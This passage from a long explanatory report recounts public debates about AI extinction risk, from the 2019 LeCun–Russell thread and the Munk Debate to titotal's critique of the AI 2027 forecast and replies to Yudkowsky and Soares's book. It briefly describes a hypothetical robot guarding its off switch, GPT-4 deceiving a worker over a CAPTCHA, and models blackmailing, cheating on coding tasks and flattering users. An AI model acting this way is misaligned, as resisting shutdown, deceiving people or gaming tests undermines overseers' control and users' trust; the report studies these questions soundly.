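Pressing the button is better whenever p is above zero. LeCun replied that a designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a super-intelligent machine with open-ended goals and no safeguards. In the toy model, a safeguard is a penalty, c, for harming the human. With this penalty, pressing the button earns 1 − c, so the robot leaves the human alone whenever c is larger than p. Zador added that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't all-powerful, because they may retaliate. Like the penalty, that risk lowers the value of pressing the button.

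Russell was right about the robot he had defined, and LeCun was right that a simple penalty changes its behavior. They disagreed about whether designers can think of every penalty they need. Zador unintentionally illustrated the difficulty when he suggested that an all-powerful robot could just as well put a forcefield around its off switch. A forcefield harms nobody, so the robot incurs no penalty and receives the full reward of 1, but nobody can turn it off. Russell replied that he wanted to avoid that outcome too.

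LeCun made a better argument than his remark about stupidity when he said that people can correct objectives as problems appear. He said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun called the episode unremarkable, since people had noticed the bad effects and fixed them. He then listed what he thought they agreed on, including that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change. The remaining risk, he wrote, was that someone would inadvertently build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify.

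That statement clearly identified a central point of disagreement. Bengio replied that as systems become more powerful, they can exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and each mistake does more harm, which leaves little time to react. The copied thread ends there. LeCun also did not answer Russell's question about climate change, which Russell had raised to challenge LeCun's claim that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

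The participants were already annoyed when the thread began. LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair. In the passage he pasted, Russell calls LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false" and adds, "People have explained this to LeCun in very simple terms," but doesn't use the word "stupid". Bengio kept the thread civil by summarizing both sides, and Zador accepted much of his summary. Forum readers were grateful for a record of what unworried experts thought, though one called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate". Another later doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind.

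### Twitter in the spring of 2023

Four years later, soon after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky. LeCun said society already uses law to control superhuman entities, namely corporations. Yudkowsky answered that people's abilities don't combine well. He argued that all of Meta's employees together might not surpass the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance, so experience with regulating companies is a poor guide to controlling a superintelligence.

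LeCun called a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to vastly superhuman AI, "utterly impossible". He said that until somebody had a half-credible design for such a system, people were discussing "the sex of angels", a phrase he had also used in the 2019 thread. He thought that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make the systems safe, and so nobody would deploy them.

LeCun then accused Yudkowsky of frightening teenagers. Yudkowsky pointed out that LeCun was a senior employee at Facebook and told him, "You've contributed to a lot of cases of teenage depression".

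Some readers worried about AI risk thought LeCun was claiming that AI posed no threat. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, objected that LeCun had not said so. He took LeCun to believe that the problem looks manageable in several ways, that the danger today is very low, and that people can reconsider if things start to look bleak. Christiano still thought LeCun's estimate of the risk was unreasonably low, and put the probability of a takeoff lasting only months at more than 10%. But he thought the important disagreements were about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop if it couldn't make AI safe. He also noted that anyone who expects society to see the threat and stop has a reason to support measuring the danger and building institutions that can slow development. This possible agreement with LeCun emerged only when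 someone outside the quarrel restated his view.

LeCun misjudged other people's opinions too. In a Facebook discussion around the same time, he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that neither Bengio nor Hinton thought AI was at all likely to kill everyone. Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development and that Hinton had called the extinction of humanity "not inconceivable".

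Other readers were much less generous than Christiano. One called LeCun a troll, and several suggested that his salary kept him from understanding the danger. Another wanted people to press Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to replace LeCun. These comments are good evidence of the reception a skeptic could expect, but weak evidence about who argued better, because most of these readers already agreed with Yudkowsky.

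### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, LeCun debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" on stage in Toronto. Bengio spoke for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. LeCun opposed it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute (not to be confused with Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face).

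The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, also interviewed all four beforehand for The Hub (2023). LeCun told him that AI safety was "just another engineering problem", and compared asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone had designed it to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He said engineers would build weak systems first, improve them step by step, and stop if they couldn't make them safe, as they had with nuclear-powered cars. If criminals got powerful AI, he argued, good people, who were more numerous and better funded, would have more powerful AI.

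Melanie Mitchell had different reasons. She said that current systems have no desires of their own, and that people attribute minds to anything that talks. Her example was a widely repeated story in which GPT-4 hired a worker and lied to them to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. She said that a human had prompted GPT-4 throughout and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 couldn't access the web. She also argued that societies have many layers of protection against sudden shocks, and that talk of extinction could deprive people of some of AI's benefits.

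Tegmark described three routes to extinction: an AI whose goals don't match human goals, a murderous person with an obedient AI, and competition, in which companies and armies that keep humans in charge lose to those that don't. Bengio said he had changed his mind because of recent progress. He didn't know whether superhuman AI was three or 30 years away, but thought preparation should start immediately because the world had spent decades doing little about climate change.

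LeCun's confidence that people would stop in time was the weakest part of the skeptical case. Tegmark challenged this assumption with his argument about competition, since a company that stops may lose to one that continues. LeCun told Griffiths there was no incentive to build dangerous machines because nobody would want them, but people might want a machine that seems safe and profitable until it fails. He also said he had a potential solution to the safety problem, but that nobody had built it and "we don't know if it works". A few sentences later he said he wasn't worried because he had a solution.

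Tegmark and Bengio's argument that nobody could rule out a catastrophe was also incomplete, because it didn't show how likely one was. The skeptics disagreed with each other about how capable AI would become. LeCun expected machines to surpass people eventually, while Melanie Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would soon be able to replace people in every part of their work.

One writer in the AI risk community had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily, but was surprised by the vote and came away with a better opinion of LeCun. A self-described skeptic of AI doom thought Bengio was the best of the four debaters and Tegmark was poor, and complained that the live debate had kept everyone's arguments shallow. Another viewer observed that it is harder to mock an opponent in person than on Twitter.

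### How much the audiences moved

Before the debate, 67% of the Munk audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. An unusually high 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing to the skeptics, which implies a final vote of about 64% to 36%. The organizer awards victory to the side that gains support, so LeCun and Melanie Mitchell won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

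The exact figure is doubtful. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, gives a gain of four points, and another account puts final support for the motion at 61%, a drop of six points. The voting system failed on the night and the organizer collected votes by e-mail afterwards, so the people who voted at the end may have differed from those who voted at the start.

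Even an accurate three-point swing could occur without better arguments on the skeptical side. If the same fraction, x, of each camp switches sides, the larger camp loses more people than it gains:

support after the debate = 67 − 67x + 33x = 67 − 34x

A drop of three points requires x to be about 0.09. If 9% of each camp had switched for reasons unrelated to the debate, the skeptics would have "won" by the same margin. A small net swing can also hide a larger number of people who changed their minds, so it can't establish that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, as Munk Debates (2023) announced.

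A Harvard audience moved the other way in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department. No skeptic took part. Kestin presented counterarguments collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

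In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers 89 people gave to an anonymous survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, while the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from broad ranges, so a few changed answers could move the median a whole range. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times.

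The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

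The last row represents only two people, who lowered their estimates, so it doesn't show that experts resist the argument. The evidence for the newcomers' shift is stronger, though some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also a co-author of the survey. The audience wasn't typical either. Its median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% from a similar question in the AI Impacts survey, although that question did not ask researchers to assume unimpeded development.

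The events were three years apart, used different questions and differed in other ways, so they don't establish that an audience becomes more worried when no skeptic is present and more skeptical when two are. But if newcomers are the people most easily persuaded, an expert's absence probably matters most at introductory events, which experts have the least professional reason to attend.

### From argument to accusation

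LeCun's language became harsher after the debate. In 2025 a user of Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, asked whether Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was a "doomer" or a hype merchant. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports that LeCun called Amodei a doomer who nevertheless kept working on AGI, and said that he was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex".

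LeCun's insult contains an argument. Someone who builds a technology they think may kill everyone owes people an explanation, and many people worried about AI risk ask Anthropic for one too. LeCun's wording made it unlikely that he would get an answer.

Unlike most skeptics, LeCun was motivated to keep arguing because he, too, believed he was fighting a serious threat. In a long 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He thought that people who wanted to keep AI closed for safety were making this danger worse. His position also suited Meta, which was then giving away its AI models.

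The interview also shows how much the format affected LeCun's reception. LessWrong members had called him a troll over a few dozen tweets. A year later, the post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* described him as perhaps the most prominent critic of the forum's view of AI safety. Its author disagreed with parts of what he said but found him "articulate / thoughtful" and thought much of the interview was worth sharing.

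LeCun has since left Meta after 12 years to start AMI, a company that builds "world models", systems meant to learn how their surroundings behave instead of predicting text. In the podcast interview *EP20*, he called the plan to reach superintelligence by enlarging language models "complete bullshit". He now has a commercial interest in that opinion, as he says the heads of AI companies do in theirs. *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he told people not to listen to chief executives about AI and job losses, and said there was "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions.

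LeCun's forecasts about language models have fared badly. In 2023 he bet that they would disappear within five years, and in 2025 he was still saying that they struggled with basic logic. By March 2026 Kestin and Soares could point to AI systems capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. This weakens his claim that dangerous capabilities are far off, but not his separate claim that intelligent machines will have no wish to dominate anyone.

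In 2026 LeCun also returned to the complaint he had made against Yudkowsky, saying that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. Some people do suffer from this fear. The Decoder had earlier quoted members of an online group run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, who described months of grief and trouble sleeping. But a few messages from campaigners are weak evidence about teenagers in general, and Angelo found no research even on how warnings about jobs affect high school students.

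### Why online argument wears people down

Contemptuous remarks spread easily online. LeCun's five-point answer to Russell is known mainly to close followers of the subject, while his one-line reply about Amodei became a news story. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* describes X, formerly Twitter, as the place where AI researchers discuss papers, job moves and technical disputes. A researcher who loses an argument there may therefore do so in front of future employers and collaborators. Posts can also reach a much larger audience, as when an Anthropic researcher's 2026 resignation post received more than 100 million views.

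Online arguments also have no natural end, whereas a stage debate finishes after an hour or two and nobody expects the speakers to continue afterward. LeCun wrote nine of the 33 comments in the copied 2019 thread, more than anyone else, and still left questions open. In the interview before the Munk Debate, he repeated two of his arguments from 2019, that orangutans have no desire to dominate and that good AI would defeat bad AI. Each new opponent can restart the discussion, and whoever stops first appears to concede. The unpaid effort this demands is clearest on the forums.

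LeCun was also outnumbered. He and Yudkowsky argued one on one, but so many readers then criticized LeCun's tweets in detail that he could not have answered them all. A prominent expert who is worried about AI risk faces the same problem among skeptics. With so many critics, at least one is likely to be abusive even if most are polite, and people tend to remember the abusive one.

Remarks in these quarrels also get repeated out of context. LeCun brought up Russell's remark from Vanity Fair in a discussion that might have gone better without it. People now treat LeCun's own phrases about stupidity and the sex of angels as a summary of his view, although he also wrote that designing good objectives is hard and that there would be mistakes.

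The evidence in this section does not measure how often these pressures silence AI experts. The best comparison is a 2021 survey by the journal Nature of 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19. More than two-thirds reported negative experiences as a result. Of those surveyed, 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15% had received death threats. Those who suffered personal attacks most often were also the most likely to say the experience had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media again.

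Nature recruited many of these scientists through science media centers, which put journalists in touch with experts. Taking part was voluntary, and people with bad experiences had more reason to answer, so the percentages probably overstate how common abuse was. But the survey may have missed scientists who withdrew from the media after receiving threats, because the centers might no longer have listed them. The survey is better evidence that attacks discourage scientists than of how many scientists suffer them.

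The survey of COVID-19 scientists supports only part of the comparison with AI. Those scientists often faced threats from strangers, whereas LeCun's recorded troubles are insults, accusations about his motives and one call for his replacement. A junior researcher may fear a senior colleague's scorn more than a stranger's, but the survey wasn't designed to test that.

### Who can afford a quarrel

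LeCun's position almost certainly helped him. He could not lose his Turing Award over a tweet, and he had a university post as well as his job at Meta. The call to replace him had no visible effect. A similar demand could harm a researcher on a one-year contract even if the employer rejected it. In the French data, too, senior scientists did more to popularize science than junior ones.

Seniority can't be the whole explanation, because most senior skeptics don't behave like LeCun. Temperament clearly plays a part, since AI risk isn't what made him combative. He also quarreled with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, over what such models can do. Marcus recalls in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that the two had shared stages amicably in the mid-2010s. By late 2022 they were trading insults, neither wanted to speak to the other, and someone had briefly considered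 a libel suit.

LeCun's job at Meta protected him only partly. Readers worried about AI risk cited it to dismiss his opinions, and one supposed that he wrote every tweet with the company's HR department in mind. A professor without industry ties would have had less money and influence behind them, but would have been harder to accuse of speaking for an employer.

The friendships seem to have survived, at least until the Munk Debate. That day LeCun called Hinton "an old friend" and Bengio "my friend", while saying he disagreed with both. People who have worked together for decades can treat a public dispute as one episode among many, but a young researcher whom others know only from a hostile thread doesn't have that advantage.

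We can only infer whether LeCun made it harder for others to speak, but the case is fairly strong for worried researchers. When one of the field's most honored scientists says that anyone who fears AI and builds it must be dishonest, corrupt or deluded, a student who shares the fear and wants a job in the industry has good reason to keep quiet. Tegmark told Griffiths before the debate that he had not foreseen the "actively snarky dismissal" of people who worried. But Tegmark compared the other side to the deniers in the film *Don't Look Up*, so a hesitant skeptic could have made the same complaint about him.

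LeCun's quarrels could have encouraged other skeptics to speak publicly or discouraged them. He made their opinion respectable by holding it, and he drew attacks that might otherwise have been aimed at people with less protection. But he also became the standard example of a skeptic, so a researcher who merely thinks the probability of extinction is low may now have to explain first that they don't think Amodei is corrupt or that a catastrophe would require stupid engineers.

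## An unpaid critic's explanation: skeptics have little reason to argue

LeCun had a large audience and a cause to fight for. Most skeptics have neither, and a writer who uses the pseudonym titotal thinks this explains much of what the public sees of the debate. Titotal is a computational physicist, not a machine learning researcher, and writes long, unpaid skeptical articles for the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers take AI risk seriously. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) claims "some familiarity" with AI but adds, "I am certainly no expert". Titotal therefore has no reputation in AI to lose, and the pseudonym protects any reputation titotal has in other fields.

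### Why no atheists knock on doors

In a 2024 essay on motivation gaps, titotal described an imaginary man called Dave, who has never thought about whether God exists. Two polite Christians knock on his door with glossy brochures and well-prepared arguments. Dave wants to hear the other side too, so he waits several months for atheists to knock. None do, so he looks for them online and finds a forum full of bad jokes and complaints about parents. The forum contains few real arguments, and the Christians have an answer to each of them, so Dave concludes that God is probably real.

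titotal, an atheist, thinks Dave went wrong by treating the quality of the advocacy as evidence. Christians who believe that unconverted people may suffer forever have a strong reason to print brochures and visit strangers, but atheism gives nobody a reason to do the same. Most atheists get on with their lives, which leaves the forum to people who are bitter about religion or enjoy mocking it. Dave would have met polite Christians and rude atheists whether or not God exists.

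Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone has some duty to prevent it, which means persuading other people, raising money and preparing answers to common objections. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny has no such duty, and though they may consider the worry a mistake, working on climate change or poverty will seem a better use of their time. If worried people propose a policy the skeptic dislikes, such as a six-month pause in AI development, the skeptic can oppose it without rebutting the claim that AI is dangerous.

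By titotal's estimate, AI safety had about half a billion dollars in funding in 2024 and dozens of organizations with hundreds of full-time employees. Almost no organization existed to argue that existential risk from AI was negligible. A newcomer comparing the two sides would find that AI safety groups offered professional articles, videos and local meetings, while skeptics offered mostly insults.

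### What moves the critics who do write

Some skeptics write anyway, but titotal thinks their motives usually make their writing worse. One motive is moral backlash, the belief that the AI risk community is doing harm. The essay's examples include Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who sees talk of extinction as an excuse for ignoring discrimination, and the "effective accelerationists", who fear that worried people will delay a technological utopia. People who fear a movement tend to write about it with hostility. LeCun, who fears concentrated power, fits this description too.

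Politics can also motivate people to argue. Once Americans associated climate change with the left, conservative newspapers and television had a reason to dispute it. But people who argue to win hide facts that help their opponents. Paid critics are more likely to stay calm, though they have an incentive to agree with whoever pays them.

Critics who dislike prominent people are more likely to attack them than their arguments, and titotal admits to some personal dislike. But titotal's main motive was entertainment, and debunking the claim that a super-AI could derive general relativity from a blade of grass was "way more fun" than arguing with political extremists. Most writers who only want to amuse their readers don't bother to be fair or thorough.

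Curiosity about the truth ought to produce better criticism, but curiosity alone gives an outsider no reason to address this error rather than one of the many others on the internet.

Critics inside the movement are politer and know the subject, but titotal warned against relying on them. These critics share the movement's assumptions, so its members may hear only from people who are wrong in similar ways. Many of them also depend on the movement for their jobs and friendships. People who stop believing in AI risk tend to gradually leave, which makes agreement among the remaining insiders look more impressive than it is.

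### The cost of writing for nothing

To write credible criticism, titotal had to learn the community's jargon, spend hours following its debates, and spend dozens more writing articles that forum readers might mildly approve of and then ignore. Forum members were mostly kind, and titotal was proud of the work. But it took time from other things and was sometimes "quite unpleasant and harmful to my mental health". By 2024 titotal had not earned "a single cent" from the articles. Competitions for criticism were little help because nobody can count on winning. Looking back, titotal did not think writing the articles had been a rational decision.

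This account comes from one critic who kept writing. Critics who found it too burdensome and stopped after one article rarely publish an essay explaining why.

The community may make the problem worse by giving hostile critics more attention than careful ones, which may encourage critics to be rude. When the essay appeared, many forum members were discussing a hostile magazine article about effective altruism, and some of the movement's best-known writers had replied to it. At the same time, the philosopher David Thorstad was presenting a careful academic paper against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself, and received modest approval and a few comments. titotal suggested that readers promote a good skeptical article over an equally good worried one because skeptical articles are rarer, while admitting that this would benefit titotal.

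### Checking the AI 2027 forecast

The most substantial test of what an unpaid critic can do came in June 2025, two months after a small group called the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027". It is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

At first titotal was "happy to dismiss this work and just wait for their predictions to fail". titotal read the code only after the story kept spreading and some people began to base life decisions on it. This delay fits the motivation gap, since titotal acted only when the idea seemed to be doing harm.

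The critique covers one part of the project, a computer model that forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model starts from measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. The model used an 80% success rate and a starting horizon of 15 minutes, which first doubled in 4.5 months. In about 40% of the simulations, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

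The doubling times form a series with a finite sum:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the sum, so an AI system that could work for only a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could work for an hour. A Reddit user had similarly changed the starting horizon in the full model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

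*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a long reply published in December 2025, argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily an AI system improves depends on how capable it already is. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, and if each of those also took 10% less time than the one before, they would add about 160 years to the forecast.

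It doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10% less time. The authors conceded that their original reasoning about this was "underdeveloped", but they now thought they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight. They argued that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must speed up at some point. titotal considered an infinite horizon absurd, since it would mean completing a task that takes a human forever. The two sides were partly using different definitions. The authors measured AI against people, whereas many of their critics thought the horizon measured how difficult a task is in itself.

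A more damaging point was that the data could fit very different forecasts. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit them, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some points. The curves put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never. The authors liked this part and said it would have suited their own blog.

titotal also found a plain mistake. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research and would do so more and more. Run backward, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools sped up progress by only 3% to 30%. The authors traced the problem to a bug. Their model began with research running at 1.1 times its normal speed and ended at 8.5 times. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of those two numbers. The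 authors had meant to average only the extra speed and then add the 1 back:

as written: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

At the halfway point, simulated research was running about 64% faster than the authors intended. Fixing this bug moved the median arrival date back by nine months.

Another complaint was about a graph the authors had shared widely. It appeared to show the model's forecast but did not come from the model. The authors apologized and found a further bug in the graph themselves. They also pointed out that the real model predicted slower progress in 2025 than the graph showed, so using it would have made the latest AI results look like stronger support for their forecast. titotal also apologized, for wrongly accusing the authors of leaving a parameter out of their write-up.

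### What the critique changed

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked a draft of the critique for factual errors. On the day the critique came out, he replied that it was not strong enough to overturn the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, or to move the group's overall median much. He later added that it could plausibly move the median significantly after all.

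The authors had offered to pay people who found mistakes. They gave $500 each to another critic, Peter Johnson, and to titotal, whose article was almost as long as the document it criticized. According to *Response to titotal's critique*, fixing everything the two had pointed out, along with a few smaller problems, moved the median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's settings. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

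That same December, AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version had. Most of the change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, the part of the old model that had contained the bug.

The forecasts then moved back toward the original date. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI coding was improving faster than expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". One was strong disagreement about whether growth would be faster than exponential, the point on which titotal had challenged them.

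By November the group was more alarmed than ever. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. All of them now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

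titotal was right that the 2025 model gave poor support for an early date, but the early date now looks more plausible than it did then. titotal was also confident that AI could not rapidly improve itself through better software alone, and that confidence now looks misplaced. The critique also warned that even the wide ranges in AI 2027 severely understated the uncertainty, and this warning has held up well. Less than three months before the November update, the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4%.

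When a forum reader asked for titotal's thoughts on the replacement model, titotal replied that they were "not super excited about revisiting the model, to be honest". The authors had meanwhile decided to update their forecasts every quarter.

### How much the argument proves

Forum readers raised some good objections to the 2024 essay. One doubted that money or motivation turns a hostile critic into a careful one. This reader argued that people who do careful work on AI risk would not start writing nasty articles if they lost their salaries, and that many of them began when working on the subject meant losing money and social standing. Another reader defended the narrower claim that motivation is necessary for careful criticism but not sufficient. A third pointed out that Gebru has published rigorous papers as well as hostile posts, and that people in the community dismiss her because of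 the posts without answering the papers.

The narrower claim is the one worth keeping, and an example with invented percentages shows how it affects the evidence. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, looks for criticism and finds only weak objections. If capable critics reliably spoke up, the reader might expect this result 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. If few capable critics bother, the result is likely either way, say 95% and 80% of the time.

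capable critics speak up: 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.30) = 75%

few of them bother: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

The motivation gap removes most of the support that weak criticism seems to give the claim. Weak criticism would be evidence against the claim only if the second figure fell below 50%.

This explanation also doesn't show that skeptical experts are keeping strong arguments to themselves. AI 2027 had hundreds of reviewers before publication, according to its authors, yet titotal's critique shows that valuable criticism can still go unwritten until someone is annoyed enough to write it. But titotal was criticizing a predicted date, not the argument that advanced AI could kill people. Many researchers don't know the basic terms of that argument, so their private objections may be no better than the ones already in print.

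titotal also warned against assuming that the less motivated side is right. The people who thought that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer cared more than those who didn't, and they were correct. Climate change shows that a gap can close without improving the truth of what people hear. On titotal's theory, people who deny it should hardly bother to argue, yet climate denial is popular, well organized and well funded. Fossil fuel companies had billions of dollars at stake and paid for it.

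The theory also does not easily explain why many worried experts kept quiet for years, since a duty to persuade should have made them speak. Their fear of looking like cranks, or their employers' rules, must have outweighed that duty.

### Industry money since 2024

In 2024 titotal predicted that technology companies might start paying people to debunk AI risk if regulation ever threatened their profits. titotal argued that fear of AI had so far done those companies little harm, and that people who feared AI had even helped to start OpenAI.

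Large sums arrived the following year. In August 2025 Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, which are US political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The network's stated purpose, quoted in Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*, was to "elect pro-innovation candidates at scale". Its backers included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By April 2026 the network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

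The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill to regulate AI and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favors regulation, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Bores. He lost, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

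Leading the Future then became more cautious. The original investigation, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), describes AI super PACs changing tactics after a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans they supported still lost in November, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined total for AI and cryptocurrency super PACs at $250 million and reports that most of what they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

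This only partly confirms the prediction. The companies' allies started spending once regulation became a serious prospect, but they spent on candidates and advertising, not on experts who might explain why AI won't cause extinction. That fits another of titotal's points, that people who dislike a policy can fight it without arguing about the idea behind it. For example, a candidate can promise light regulation without discussing whether AI could cause extinction.

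Industry money may even be a disadvantage for skeptical researchers with no ties to the industry. Readers who dismissed LeCun because of his Meta salary can now suspect far less prominent skeptics of working for the industry too.

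## The replies to "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Even skeptics who are motivated to argue have to choose what to argue against. They often complain that they can't tell, because the case for AI risk is spread across two decades of essays, papers and forum threads by writers who disagree with each other. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that seemed to give critics a single text to answer.

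Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers "grow" AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part, so nobody can specify what a system will end up wanting. Evolution favored people who survived and reproduced, yet it produced a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Similarly, they argue, a superintelligent AI trained to be helpful would probably have strange goals of its own, and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Engineers can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to defeat humanity, but the methods must work on the first try once AI is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligent AI. They want to ban owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

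### The Mechanize essay

The AI industry spent its political money on candidates and advertising, but three founders of an AI company answered the argument. Their company, Mechanize, aims to "enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy", and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) noted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that critics accuse them of working to destroy the world. They wanted to engage with these critics but found "no standard argument to respond to". They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because Yudkowsky is the community's central figure and because the book came closer than anything else to a canonical case.

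Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the book contains almost no evidence. In the chapter on why training produces unwanted goals, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but practically no research. An online supplement to the book lists six kinds of real misbehavior by AI models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and encouraging users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that the list was just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues replied that all of this behavior is recognizably human, and also rare.

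Collier (2025) made a similar point in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk. Collier worries about superintelligent AI and has no company to defend. She observed that when a chatbot flatters users into dependency, the motive isn't alien, since flattery keeps people using the product.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues answered that anyone could say the same of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot nobody should believe in one. The rule for updating on evidence helps to locate the disagreement:

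odds of good motives afterward = odds beforehand × (chance of the behavior given good motives ÷ chance of the behavior given bad motives)

If friendly behavior is about equally likely either way, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. We know from long experience with coworkers that poisoners are extremely rare, so the cookies are safe to eat. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent AI. The example correctly implies that suspicion isn't evidence, but it doesn't supply the starting odds, which are what the two sides disagree about.

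Barnett and colleagues also criticized the comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They thought training was more like raising a child, which has fairly predictable results. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

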